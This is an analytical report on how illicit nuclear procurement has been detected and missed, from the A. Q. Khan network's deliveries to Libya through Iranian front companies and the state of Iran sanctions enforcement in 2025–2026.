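Political support has not obviously grown since then. From 2005, the agency's annual General Conference passed resolutions that welcomed the analysis of supply and procurement information. In the IAEA's *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (2024), the states only "take note" of this work, which is cooler diplomatic language, and again invite all states to cooperate. It is unclear whether they renewed the invitation in 2025. The IAEA's list of that year's resolutions has none with the usual safeguards title, but it includes an untitled one from 19 September.

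The IAEA director general's report for the year to June 2025, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), mentions trade information and satellite images among the sources for the agency's analysts. Its section on information analysis does not mention suppliers' reports of enquiries, and neither does Mead's account of an analyst's day. This is weak evidence that the outreach has faded, because the agency promised to keep the information confidential and would not advertise it. The agency's more public dealings with industry emphasise other things. World Nuclear News' *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (2026) recommends "safeguards by design", which means planning new nuclear plants so that they are easy to inspect. That advice is for companies building declared plants and would be of little use to a pump maker that receives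 a suspicious enquiry.

Ian Stewart, who led a British project on illicit trade, wrote in slides that the IAEA "doesnt see illicit trade". That is too strong if states still pass enquiries on to the agency, but it is probably close to true for most purchases.

### Central collection and commercial secrecy

Firms have reason to object to central collection, because the enquiries they receive could show rivals who their potential customers are and what those customers want. Salisbury proposes that a neutral third party remove anything that could identify the reporting company before sharing the information. The analyst loses little, mainly needing the sender, the goods, the date and the stated end-user. A code number for each supplier would show whether three reports came from three firms or one.

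Project Alpha, which Stewart led at King's College London, began in 2011 with British government money. In its first two years it worked with more than 300 firms and trade bodies and collected data on suspicious enquiries. King's College London's *NSG publishes good practice guidance* (2013) reports that the project also invited companies to follow voluntary guidelines, which the British government had drafted for the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Salisbury found that companies were often keen to share information if they could do it cheaply and confidentially. He worked on the project, so he was not neutral, but the number of firms involved suggests that secrecy did not prevent cooperation.

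The project's weakness was that it depended on one person. Nonpro Archive's *Project Alpha* (2022) records that the project ended when Stewart moved to another institute in early 2020. A collection of enquiries becomes more valuable with age, as old reports match new ones, so it needs an owner that will last. A government office would last longer, but firms that fear prosecution would be less willing to talk to it.

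Anonymity is also much harder to provide for suppliers of goods on the machine-industry watch list. An unnamed report from one of 300 firms is fairly safe, but only about five firms lead in precision speed reducers, and anyone in the trade could probably guess which of them had written a given report. A collector would need to persuade only those five, though, and could promise never to show them each other's reports. The bigger difficulty is that these firms have no reason to find a large order suspicious. Any sales department would welcome an order for 600,000 reducers from an unknown robotics company. The collector would therefore have to ask for all enquiries above a certain size, which is much more intrusive than anything Project Alpha asked for.

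### Refusing the sale or watching the buyer

A supplier that reports an enquiry still has to decide how to answer it. The vacuum manufacturer told its offices not to fill the requests, and a firm acting alone should nearly always do the same. Supplying goods that it suspects are for a weapons programme may be a crime, and the firm cannot track them after they leave the warehouse.

A government can stop a suspicious sale or let it go ahead under surveillance. According to Stewart's slides, spotting illicit trade can frustrate a purchase and provide insight into what a programme is attempting. These benefits can conflict. Stopping the sale keeps the goods out of the plant but may teach the buyer which suppliers to avoid. If the government lets the sale go ahead, investigators might learn the shipping route, the middlemen and perhaps the location of the plant. They might also lose the shipment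 in a free-trade zone, and so help the programme without learning anything.

The 2006 case suggests that refusing suspicious enquiries loses less information than one might fear. The same trading companies were still looking for suspect goods in 2007 and 2008, so the refusals had neither stopped them nor driven them into hiding. But this is only one case, and nobody can count the buyers who did disappear after a refusal.

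As a middle course, a supplier can keep talking without delivering anything, by asking about the application, requesting an end-user statement and taking its time over the quotation. In the 2012 American indictment, an undercover agent was told that the mass spectrometer was for uranium hexafluoride, an admission that didn't require a delivery. Stalling works until the buyer loses patience, and it requires the firm and the authorities to cooperate from the first message.

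Delivering the goods as bait makes most sense when the buyer could easily get them elsewhere, because refusal would then achieve little, and least sense for choke-point items. The case for refusal is stronger still when the buyer is building a machine industry, since a gear-grinding machine would make gears for more machines, and the harm from delivering it would grow with the industry.

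## Following parts through the A. Q. Khan network

As early as the late 1970s, American officials chose to watch A. Q. Khan instead of stopping him. He had worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European uranium enrichment company, and had taken copied centrifuge blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers home to Pakistan. Laufer writes in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) that the Americans twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him so that American monitoring could continue. Over the next two decades, his buying network began selling whole enrichment plants. British and American agencies then watched it for three and a half years before breaking it up.

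### From buying to selling

By the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory was replacing Pakistan's first centrifuge model, the P-1, with the P-2, which Laufer says could spin twice as fast. This left Khan with surplus P-1 parts. He also reportedly ordered twice as many new components as Pakistan needed and exported the extra ones through the channels he had used for imports. Western intelligence services seem to have completely missed that he had started exporting, because they believed he was working only for Pakistan.

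Doubled orders are hard to spot because Khan's buyers were asking the same suppliers for the same kinds of goods, only in larger quantities. An analyst can call a quantity excessive only with a separate estimate of what the plant needs, and purchases were probably among the best evidence for the size of Pakistan's plant. Anyone who assumed that every part was for Pakistan would have concluded that the plant was bigger than it was, or that many centrifuges were breaking. The Americans who followed the Bitterfeld calcium, by contrast, could compare it with an ore estimate.

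Sales from old stock left even less evidence, because they required no new orders. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who became Khan's chief lieutenant, later described one to the Malaysian police (Royal Malaysia Police, *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation*, 2004). He said that in 1994 or 1995 Khan had him send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai, on a ship owned by an Iranian company. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. The sale involved no Western supplier and no letter of credit, so port and shipping clerks were probably the only people outside the deal who had a record of it.

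Khan had begun offering centrifuges even earlier, but the IAEA learned this only in 2007, when members of the network described contacts that Libya had left out of its account. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan offered the technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984, and Libya declined because the project seemed too demanding. Libya agreed to a deal in 1991, but a UN embargo the next year left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the agency that they had seen the stored equipment and received some of it.

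One offer did leave a paper record, a one-page memo that Iraq's intelligence service wrote in October 1990. It described an intermediary who claimed to represent Khan and offered a bomb design, help with enrichment, and goods from Western Europe through a company that Khan owned in Dubai. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, describe how UN inspectors found the memo in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq's weapons scientists had suspected a sting, and Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer. The IAEA therefore had written evidence of Khan's selling eight years before the network was exposed, but it had still not settled whether the offer was genuine when its inspectors left Iraq in 1998.

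### The Libyan order

In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more, which Khan could supply largely from Pakistan's old stock. Two sample P-2 machines arrived in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000, far too many to supply that way, and later raised the order to 10,000. Each machine has about 100 parts, so the network had to find around a million. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that the finished plant could have made about 250 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for more than ten bombs.

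To fill this order, the network had to buy metal, machine tools and workshop time from ordinary firms, and ordinary firms keep records.

The aluminium came from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German dealer. According to the Malaysian police, the subsidiary sold 300 tonnes of bars and tubes for machining at Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia. The police stressed that the alloys, grades 6061 and 6082, were not on any control list. Customs declarations would have described the shipments as ordinary aluminium, which Malaysia imports in far larger quantities, so trade statistics would not have revealed them.

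The commercial papers were much more informative, but only Bikar, SCOPE and the metal brokers had them. Albright's American research group, the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), obtained hundreds of these papers in 2004 and published a few as *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). One delivery note lists a tube 2.3 metres long, with an outer diameter of 212 mm and an inner diameter of 168 mm. SCOPE cut each such tube into two outer casings for P-2 centrifuges.

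Those measurements give a rough size for the programme. A tube of that shape weighs about 82 kilograms, so 300 tonnes of metal could have made at most about 7,400 casings, and fewer if some of the metal went into other parts. In 2002, someone who had the delivery notes and knew the dimensions of a P-2 casing could have worked out that a customer wanted thousands of centrifuges.

The papers also contradict the police on one point. An invoice from June 2002 includes tubes of a stronger alloy, 7075, for P-1 rotors. ISIS notes that such tubes are on international dual-use lists and usually need a licence. But neither Singapore nor Malaysia belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so an official who saw the invoice might not have acted on it.

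Tahir gave SCOPE, a firm with about 30 permanent staff, a one-off order worth 13 million ringgit, or about $3.4 million at the time. Laufer gives the value as $13 million, probably confusing the currencies. The staff believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Tahir also placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, in the factory as a consultant. Tinner's father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, and the family supplied most of the machine tools, which came from Britain and France.

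Tinner took back each drawing as soon as the staff had finished the part, and he erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. He left behind the delivery notes and packing lists, which the police later used to reconstruct four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police had some reason to treat SCOPE gently, since the prime minister's son had a stake in its parent company, according to the Taipei Times (2008). But their account of the shipments rests on documents and names the Dubai addresses.

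All four shipments went to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai. An earlier delivery note, from August 2002, was made out to Gulf Technical Industries, another Dubai firm, but on Tinner's instructions the goods went to a third, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The police found no SCOPE document that mentioned Libya.

In Dubai the network gave the goods new papers that named Tahir as the sender and Libya as the destination. Only the network and its shipping agents could connect these papers with SCOPE's. Mirror statistics might have shown no discrepancy, because the parts did go from Malaysia to the Emirates. Albright and Hinderstein write that Dubai's free-trade zone, the natural place to look, applied few meaningful controls. They add that most items found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once.

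The relabelling was careless in one respect, since the parts were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo when they were loaded onto the German-owned freighter *BBC China*. On 4 October 2003, after the ship had passed through the Suez Canal on its way to Libya, the authorities diverted it to Taranto in southern Italy and removed five containers. The police list nine types of aluminium part from them, 25,442 pieces in all. There were 2,208 each of the casings, molecular pumps and crash rings, which suggests one of each per machine. That would be enough for more than a fifth of Libya's order, although there were only 1,056 of the stationary tubes.

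The parts were hard to identify even by sight. Malaysian nuclear experts who looked at photographs of them said they "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". The police added that one had to know about the secret network before drawing any conclusion. They were defending a Malaysian company, but a customs officer in Taranto who opened the boxes by chance would probably have had the same trouble.

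### Why the ship stopped at Taranto

Human sources and other secret intelligence led to the seizure. Purchase records alone could hardly have done so, because each purchase had an innocent explanation and Libya appeared only on the last leg of the journey.

By April 2000, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, had linked Khan to enrichment equipment for a customer thought to be Libya. By 2002 it knew about the Malaysian production. Salisbury, writing in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), says that Western intelligence had moles in the network by the time of the seizure. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* attributes the network's detection to the CIA's penetration of a Malaysian company making centrifuge parts. Leonard Weiss, reviewing Albright's book *Peddling Peril*, writes that Tinner, his brother and their father became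 CIA agents and gave important information.

Shipping documents mattered at the very end. By one account that Salisbury cites, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. Those numbers come from shipping documents, so somebody had seen the documents or passed them on, but that person first had to know which of Dubai's many shipments to look at. Likewise, whoever directed the American spy satellite that reportedly tracked the ship had to know which ship to follow, since a satellite cannot pick out a freighter by its cargo.

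The Washington Times (2004) gives a different version, in which America's signals intelligence agency received an intercepted communication about Khan and Tahir in early October 2003. An intercept may have settled which ship to stop and when, but it cannot have started the case. CIA director George Tenet had already told Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in New York on 24 September that Khan was selling Pakistan's nuclear secrets, according to the newspaper Dawn's report on Tenet's memoir.

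It is less clear who the sources were and when they began. Some reports say Urs Tinner was working for the CIA as early as 2000 or 2001, but Swiss prosecutors dated his formal relationship with the agency to 2003. Tinner has said he falsified some of the components. The Bikar papers count against an early start. In March 2002, at Tinner's request, SCOPE sent drawings showing which aluminium tubes were faulty, and Bikar asked its Swiss broker for a discount on about 20 per cent of the deliveries. ISIS reads this as a sign that Tinner then wanted the centrifuge parts to be good. This is suggestive, but a secret agent would also have had to do his job convincingly. If the prosecutors are right, what Britain and America knew in 2000 came from someone else.

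Export licensing offices and police forces did not share this knowledge. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer*, which draws on the Swiss prosecution of the Tinners, calls the family's help to Libya "all but invisible to authorities for many years".

### Parts that the watchers missed

Tahir told the police that the same ship also carried a Turkish supplier's aluminium castings and a dynamo for Libya, and that these went through untouched. Two weeks later, he said, he sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from a second Turkish supplier through Dubai without trouble. Tahir was a prisoner with reasons to shift attention, but Albright and Hinderstein also report that the *BBC China* carried many Turkish-made centrifuge parts that nobody intercepted. In March 2004 another container of P-2 parts arrived in Libya, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

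These omissions are consistent with a seizure based on sources in the Malaysian part of the network. A search of all the Libya-bound cargo on the ship would probably have found the Turkish goods.

The South African branch was a much bigger omission. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* traces it to a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, a German-born engineer who ran a consulting firm near Johannesburg, to find a manufacturer for "pipe work systems", supposedly for a refinery. Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, who had worked in South Africa's old enrichment programme and now owned the engineering company Tradefin. Wisser received a $1 million commission.

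Over the next three years Tradefin built a two-storey steel system to feed uranium gas into 1,000 centrifuges and collect the product. It weighed about 200 tons, and South Africa's counter-proliferation chief valued it at about $33 million. The structure stood in an open area of the factory where visitors could see it.

Records from those years were plentiful but scattered. Tradefin had drawings, test results and invoices. Banks in Zurich, Dubai and Liechtenstein handled Wisser's commission. In 2003 Meyer's bank received a payment, and he told Wisser in alarm that it had come from Libya. South African customs had a record of a specialised lathe that Gulf Technical Industries sent to Tradefin in late 2000. The plan was to make centrifuge rotors on it, but Tradefin couldn't get the right steel and returned the lathe a year later.

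Tahir told his Malaysian interrogators that Gotthard Lerch, a German middleman, had tried and failed to obtain pipes for the Libyan project from South Africa. He did not mention Tradefin. The lead to the company came from the lathe, which American investigators found in Libya after Muammar Gaddafi renounced his weapons programme in December 2003, along with a trail of import and export records. They asked South Africa to investigate Tradefin the same month. The South African police could find only that a lathe had entered the country and left again. The piping system was not in the export records because Tradefin had not yet exported it. The company had packed it into 11 containers and was still waiting for a shipping address.

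The enquiry alarmed Wisser, who said later that he had urged Meyer to melt the steel down and burn the drawings. Meyer regarded the system as a work of art and kept it. When the police raided the factory on 1 September 2004, nine months after the American request, they found all 11 containers and five trunks of documents. If Meyer had destroyed everything, the police would have had only the lathe record.

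### The dispute over waiting

By early 2003 the British and American governments had decided to shut down the network. Britain had held off until then so that its agencies could learn the full extent of the network and more about its customers' programmes. The next table compares what British intelligence had concluded with what Libya received.

| Date | British assessment | Deliveries to Libya |
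| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2000 | Khan linked to enrichment equipment for a customer, probably Libya | |
| September 2000 | Network expanding to mass-produce parts | Two P-2 centrifuges, first cylinders of uranium gas |
| February 2001 | | Larger cylinder, making about 2 tonnes of gas in all |
| Late 2001 to early 2002 | | Precision machine workshop, bomb designs |
| July 2002 | Khan central to all of Libya's nuclear weapons work | |
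| December 2002 | | P-2 parts begin to arrive in quantity |
| January 2003 | Particular concern about Libya's progress | |
| October 2003 | | Seizure of five containers |

The best argument for watching the network is that an early move against it would probably have failed in Pakistan. Khan was a national hero and ran the plant that made the country's bomb material. When the Americans complained about him, the Pakistani government usually denied everything, and the Americans were unwilling or unable to show enough evidence to change its mind. Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory in March 2001, partly over his suspected sales, but Tahir signed the SCOPE contract nine months later. Khan ran the business through his associates in Dubai, so losing his official post did not stop it.

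As Salisbury points out, the seizure gave the Americans and British evidence they could show others without exposing their sources. They used it with the Libyans, who were still deciding how much to admit. Libya's disclosure then produced the documents and the lathe that led investigators to South Africa. Khan was arrested after Secretary of State Colin Powell telephoned Musharraf in early 2004 and told him the Americans were about to go public. In 2000 the Americans would not have had a factory, cargo or Libyan confession to make public.

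The journalists Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz argue in their book *Fallout* that the United States should have acted much sooner and did too little when it finally acted, according to WVTF's *The 'Fallout' Of The CIA's Race To Get Khan* (2011). The dates support them on the worst item, the bomb designs, which reached Libya more than a year after British intelligence had connected Khan with a Libyan enrichment programme. The designs included drawings of 95 to 97 per cent of a Chinese warhead. Albright and Hinderstein judge that the warhead was too large for Libya's own missiles but could have gone on North Korean or Iranian ones.

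The watch also failed at its main purpose, which was to map the whole network. Meyer began work in early 2000 and finished in May 2003, almost exactly the period of the watch, and nobody seems to have noticed.

Waiting was a reasonable risk with the hardware but a bad one with the designs. Libya never received the rotating parts for its P-2 machines, and the IAEA found no sign that it had ever put uranium into a centrifuge. Investigators could later find and remove most of the crates, but a drawing can be copied without anything going missing. Stopping Khan in 2000 would not have made the designs secure again, since he had apparently offered one to Iraq ten years earlier, but there would have been fewer copies and fewer people holding them. A delay of three and a half years would do much more harm with an industry that doubled every year, because the industry would grow more than tenfold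 in that time.

### What later evidence changed

The IAEA's 2008 report made the information problem look worse. The agency found that members of the network had much of their sensitive material in electronic form, including some on nuclear weapon design, and that parts of it were more up to date than a related document found in Iran. The report also lists 13 countries whose companies or workshops had contributed to Libya's P-2 order, including Japan, South Korea and Liechtenstein. The agency worked out the route that Libya's cylinders of uranium gas had taken, but the impurities in the gas matched nothing in its databases, and it never identified the source.

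Research on Libya has made the hardware Khan supplied look less dangerous. Salisbury reports that much of it barely left its packing crates and that some was so poor that Khan had to send replacements. Libya also lacked the engineers to use it. Some researchers doubt that a determined state needs a supplier like Khan, because Iran has developed at least ten centrifuge models since it received his drawings. They may be underrating how much time the drawings saved. Albright and Hinderstein think the drawings let Iran skip many difficult research steps.

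American intelligence had made a related mistake before 2003. Its reports on Libya's purchases described the equipment and material in the country fairly accurately, but were less accurate about how well the Libyans could use them. At Bitterfeld, analysts had tracked the purchases of a country that could use everything it ordered, and they expected its bomb later than it came. Libya's list of purchases was nearly complete, but by its own account it never finished a single cascade, the linked group of centrifuges that enrichment requires.

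## Tracing Iranian front companies through sanctions enforcement

Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts from the Khan network, but unlike Libya it wanted to build its own plants, so it had to buy a lot of equipment itself. It placed some of those orders in the name of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. From late 1990, Western intelligence agencies intercepted telexes asking foreign firms for goods that would suit an enrichment programme.

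ISIS later obtained about 1,600 telexes from the late 1980s and early 1990s and published several studies of them in 2012. In *The Physics Research Center Telexes*, Albright and Brannan argue that the real buyer was often the Physics Research Center, a military-linked institute in north Tehran. Buying in a university's name let the center claim an educational purpose for almost anything it ordered.

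### What the university ordered

| Good | Possible use in an enrichment programme | Use that Iran later gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing machine from the German firm Schenck | Balancing centrifuge rotors | Mechanical engineering department |
| Ring magnets | Centrifuge bearings | Student experiments on magnetism |
| High-vacuum equipment | Centrifuges | Student experiments with thin coatings |
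| 45 cylinders of fluorine | Making uranium hexafluoride | Testing plastic containers |

Stein (2014), in *Concentric Circles*, adds a mass spectrometer for uranium hexafluoride to the list. *Formerly Secret Telexes Offer Window Into Iran's Nuclear Deceit*, a Washington Post report copied on the blog Little Green Footballs, describes months of telexes in which the buyer pressed a British company for the fluorine.

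The size of the fluorine order limits what it could have been for. The cylinders held 2.2 kilograms each, or 99 kilograms in all. The last step in making the centrifuge gas is

UF₄ + F₂ → UF₆

A fluorine molecule weighs 38 atomic units and a uranium atom 238, so 99 kilograms of fluorine could convert at most 620 kilograms of uranium. One bomb needs roughly five tonnes of natural uranium, so the order would have covered a long series of centrifuge tests but not production. The amount also seems large for testing plastic containers.

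The best evidence that the university was a front comes from the purchase of two whole body counters, which measure the radioactivity inside a person. Albright and Brannan (2012) trace the order in *The Telexes*. In late 1990 the American maker's agent in Vienna received enquiries from the university's telex number about the counters and a radiation analyser. But the messages carried the numbers 1149.606 and 1215.637, which fit the research centre's numbering system, and Albright and Brannan assign them to its Department 6, for radiation safety. By April 1992 the correspondence used the centre's telex number, although it was still addressed to the university. The maker's technicians installed the counters in two truck trailers inside a garage near Karaj, west of Tehran. At least one trailer ended up at the research centre's headquarters, where the IAEA learned of it in 2003.

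American licensing officials had told the maker twice that the counters did not need an individual licence. In January 1992 they refused a licence for the analyser, calling the university an "inappropriate recipient", but the front worked for the counters that same month.

In *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme* (IPS, 2014), the journalist Gareth Porter disputes that the telexes were evidence of a nuclear arms programme. In 2007 and 2008 Iran gave the IAEA the original requests from university departments, instruction manuals for the student experiments and shipping papers. Inspectors found the balancing machine in the mechanical engineering department. In February 2008 the agency called the matter "no longer outstanding at this stage". Porter concludes that American intelligence had relied on a misreading for more than a decade.

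Porter is probably right about some of the goods in the table, and ISIS should have dealt with Iran's documents. But he does not discuss the whole body counters, which never went to the university, or a request that came from the university's telex number and bore the code of the centre's centrifuge department. According to Albright and Brannan, the supplier understood that this request was for "components for nuclear research and uranium enrichment" and declined to quote. The telexes therefore show fairly clearly that a military institute hid behind a university, but they are weaker evidence that it had a substantial enrichment programme.

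They also drew attention to the wrong organisation. By Iran's account, its civilian Atomic Energy Organization was testing centrifuges in Tehran in those years. Stein thinks the military effort ran into trouble and came to depend on that work. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the secret plant at Natanz in August 2002.

### Joining two companies to one buyer

An investigator who suspects that two companies serve one buyer looks for details they share, and the telexes contain most of the usual kinds:

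- **Telephone, telex and fax numbers.** Replies have to reach the person who is really buying. The fax number 98-21-601-2983 appears in both Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)* and Iran Watch's *Sharif University of Technology*, two entries in an American database of Iranian organisations.
- **People.** Sayyed Abbas Shahmoradi-Zavareh, head of the research centre, had earlier worked for an Iranian missile maker, and he kept using some of the same trading companies after he moved.
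- **Bank accounts.** When one supplier could not get its money from Bank Sepah's Frankfurt branch, the branch sent its questions to the research centre's telex number and not to the university.
- **Delivery agents.** The courier DHL could not deliver two parcels addressed to Shahmoradi at the university, and a telex asked it to try the purchasing manager or the head of the university.
- **Addresses.** The research centre used a post box at Sharif University.

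A detail shared by two companies is weaker evidence of a link when many unrelated companies share it too. Hong Kong has roughly 1.5 million registered companies, and agents register thousands of them at a single office. Suppose a suspect firm shares its address with 2,000 others and its freight agent with 3,000. If the two details were independent, about 2,000 × 3,000 / 1,500,000 = 4 companies would match it on both by chance. If only five other companies used its phone number, the probability that any of them also shared its address by chance would be less than 1%. But the details are often not independent. An agent that rents out an address may also supply the phone number and a director, so three matches may be no stronger evidence than one. A shared bank account is better evidence, because unrelated companies rarely share one.

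Searching by name can miss people whose names are spelled differently across sources. A telex from Vienna called the university's head, Ali Akbar Salehi, "Saeehi". In September 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the director of an Iranian electronics buyer. JNS's *US sanctions 10 individuals, entities tied to Iranian military procurement networks* spells his name Ali Fotowat Almady, while The Insider's *U.S. levies sanctions on suppliers to Iran's defense industry* spells it Ali Fotovat Ahmadi. Passport numbers and dates of birth, which Treasury often publishes with a listing, avoid the problem.

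A buyer can also borrow the name of a real company. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Telexes Front Company Kala Naft* describes messages to a German supplier about ceramic balls, which chemical plants use to speed up reactions. The order used the name of Kala Naft, which buys for Iran's oil industry and would have ordinary uses for them. But one telex carried the code of the research centre's uranium conversion department. Kala Naft may have known nothing about the order, and an investigator who relied on the name alone would have investigated the wrong company.

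### A network alleged in 2026

In June 2026 American prosecutors charged Jamshid Ghomi, a US-Iranian national living in California, with conspiring to break the sanctions on Iran. He owns Faraz Pardaz Rayaneh, a computer networking company in Tehran. CBS News' *CEO of Iran tech company charged with supplying U.S. equipment* and the Los Angeles Times' *Orange County business owner supplied Iran with U.S. technology, federal prosecutors say* (2026) report the prosecutors' account, which describes every link from American sellers to Iran's nuclear agency. No court had tested these allegations at the time. The last column lists the outside records that would normally cover each link.

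| Link | Allegation | Outside record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase, 2011–2023 | Ghomi bought networking equipment through his own eBay and PayPal accounts | Account histories at both companies |
| Purchase, 2023 | He dealt directly with suppliers in Minnesota and Nebraska | Suppliers' emails, quotations and invoices |
| Shipment abroad | The goods went to middlemen in the Emirates, and in 2023 through a front company there | Carriers' papers naming an Emirati receiver |
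| Shipment to Iran | The middlemen hid goods inside larger shipments, left out the invoices and kept his name off the papers | Probably very little |
| Sale in Iran | His Tehran company supplied hundreds of customers, including the Atomic Energy Organization from 2017 to 2023 | None, unless investigators get the company's own files or messages |
| Profit, 2011–2024 | He moved more than $15 million from Iran into American bank accounts | Bank records |

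None of these records would connect a seller in Nebraska with the nuclear agency in Tehran. The link is Ghomi, who allegedly held the accounts that bought the goods, owned the company that sold them and received the profits. The Emirati front company hid his role from anyone reading a single shipping paper, but investigators could uncover it by subpoenaing his bank records. Prosecutors also say he used the proceeds to build a house in Orange County, and they want to seize his $35 million mansion.

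The amounts were small next to ordinary trade. Kim (2026), in *Feds Nab Calif. CEO For Allegedly Smuggling Tech To Iran*, gives a total of more than 250 metric tons of equipment, which averages about 20 metric tons a year from 2011 to 2023, or roughly one full shipping container. The bank transfers averaged a little over $1 million a year, while yearly sales were more than $10 million, so an estimate based only on the American bank records might have put the business at about a tenth of its real size.

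The case also provides very little information about Iran's nuclear work. Network switches are useful to any large office, and prosecutors say a relatively small part of the business went to the nuclear and military customers. The Atomic Energy Organization was a known buyer long before 2017.

### What each kind of enforcement reveals

A designation, which puts a person or company on a sanctions list, gives outsiders a name and often an address, identity numbers and a sentence or two on the target's role. According to JNS's account of the September 2026 round, Hong Kong-based EC Mojo supplied electronic components to the Iranian firm Kavoshcom, which bought for the aircraft maker HESA and the missile maker Shahid Bakeri. The supply chain is clear, but neither news account of the round gives a date, quantity or price for any shipment. Treasury needs only reasonable grounds to list someone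 and can keep its evidence secret, so an analyst should treat a designation as an informed accusation.

The asset freeze that follows a designation produces new information, mostly for the government. An American bank that holds a listed company's money must block it and report it to Treasury within ten business days. These reports may lead to other accounts, but there will be none for a Hong Kong front company with no money in America.

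Banks also report suspicious transactions before anyone is listed. FinCEN, Treasury's financial crimes unit, used financial data to identify nearly $15 billion of activity from January 2025 to August 2026 that was potentially linked to Iranian "shadow banking", or about $750 million a month (Shalal 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*). FinCEN's figure for 2024 was about $9 billion, the same monthly rate. If the two figures are comparable, two years of heavy sanctions had not reduced the flow that banks could see. Most of this money probably had nothing to do with weapons parts, because Iran uses the same exchange houses to collect payment for oil.

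Prosecutions produce the most detailed and best-tested evidence, because defendants can challenge it. In July 2026, after a 14-day trial, a Boston jury convicted Mahdi Sadeghi of conspiring to send American electronics through a company in Europe to an Iranian maker of drone navigation units. Townhall's *Massachusetts Man Convicted of Illegally Exporting U.S. Tech to Iran* (2026) quotes the Justice Department's account. Investigators had started from the Iranian end of the network. Prosecutors said when they announced the charges in December 2024 that the FBI had traced a navigation unit to the Iranian company after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan that January. Sadeghi's Iranian co-defendant is still a fugitive, as is common in these cases, so the evidence about the Iranian end has not been tested in court.

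Court evidence also arrives late. *Iranian Man Admits Smuggling Military Sonar Components to Iran Through China* (McClallen, 2026) describes a case in which the purchases were made in 2011 and 2012, the indictment came in 2014, the arrest in 2025 and the guilty plea in June 2026.

The UN panel of experts, which the Security Council set up in 2010, examined seized goods in several countries and compared the cases. It could therefore notice when one supplier or shipper was behind seizures in different places, which national prosecutors cannot easily do. Salisbury's evidence about unlisted goods came from the panel's 2013 report. The panel stopped work in January 2016, when the nuclear deal with Iran took effect.

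The deal replaced it with a procurement channel. A country that wanted to sell Iran goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists had to apply to the Security Council, and a working group of the deal's members reviewed the application and the stated end-use. Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals. The channel was useful as evidence because, while it existed, any shipment of a listed pump to Iran without approval was a violation, whatever the pump's purpose. Outside the channel, an investigator has to show that the pump was meant for a weapons programme or that the sale broke some sanctions law. The channel did not help with goods below the lists' thresholds.

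### After the return of UN sanctions

Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, let any member of the deal bring back the earlier UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany began this "snapback" in August 2025. On 26 September, China and Russia's proposal for a six-month delay failed, with four votes in favour and nine against, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). The UN Secretariat dates the return of the sanctions to 27 September, as the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)* records, and it restored the old sanctions list. Britain dates their return to 28 September and says that six resolutions returned. The dates differ only because the deadline fell at midnight GMT on 28 September, when it was still the evening of 27 September in New York.

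This formally restored every UN member's duty to enforce the arms embargo, the ban on nuclear supplies and the asset freezes on listed companies, and it ended the procurement channel. China and Russia reject all of this, saying that the procedure was invalid and that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025.

Since then, the UN system has been of little use for tracing companies. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that in April China and Russia opposed updates to the list and rejected the candidates for a new panel of experts. The names on the restored list date from before the 2015 deal, so it cannot include companies that Iran's buyers have set up since. In September the sanctions committee still had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later the two countries vetoed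 an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, due to end on 26 September. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports 11 votes in favour.

A sanctions expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether the West could recreate the panel. By that test the snapback has failed so far. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by 1 October Washington was looking for a new multilateral body to do the monitoring. Eleven countries set a precedent by forming their own team to monitor sanctions on North Korea after Russia ended the UN panel on that country in 2024. Such a team can collect and publish evidence, but Chinese officials have no duty to respond to it, and much of Iran's electronics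 comes through China and Hong Kong.

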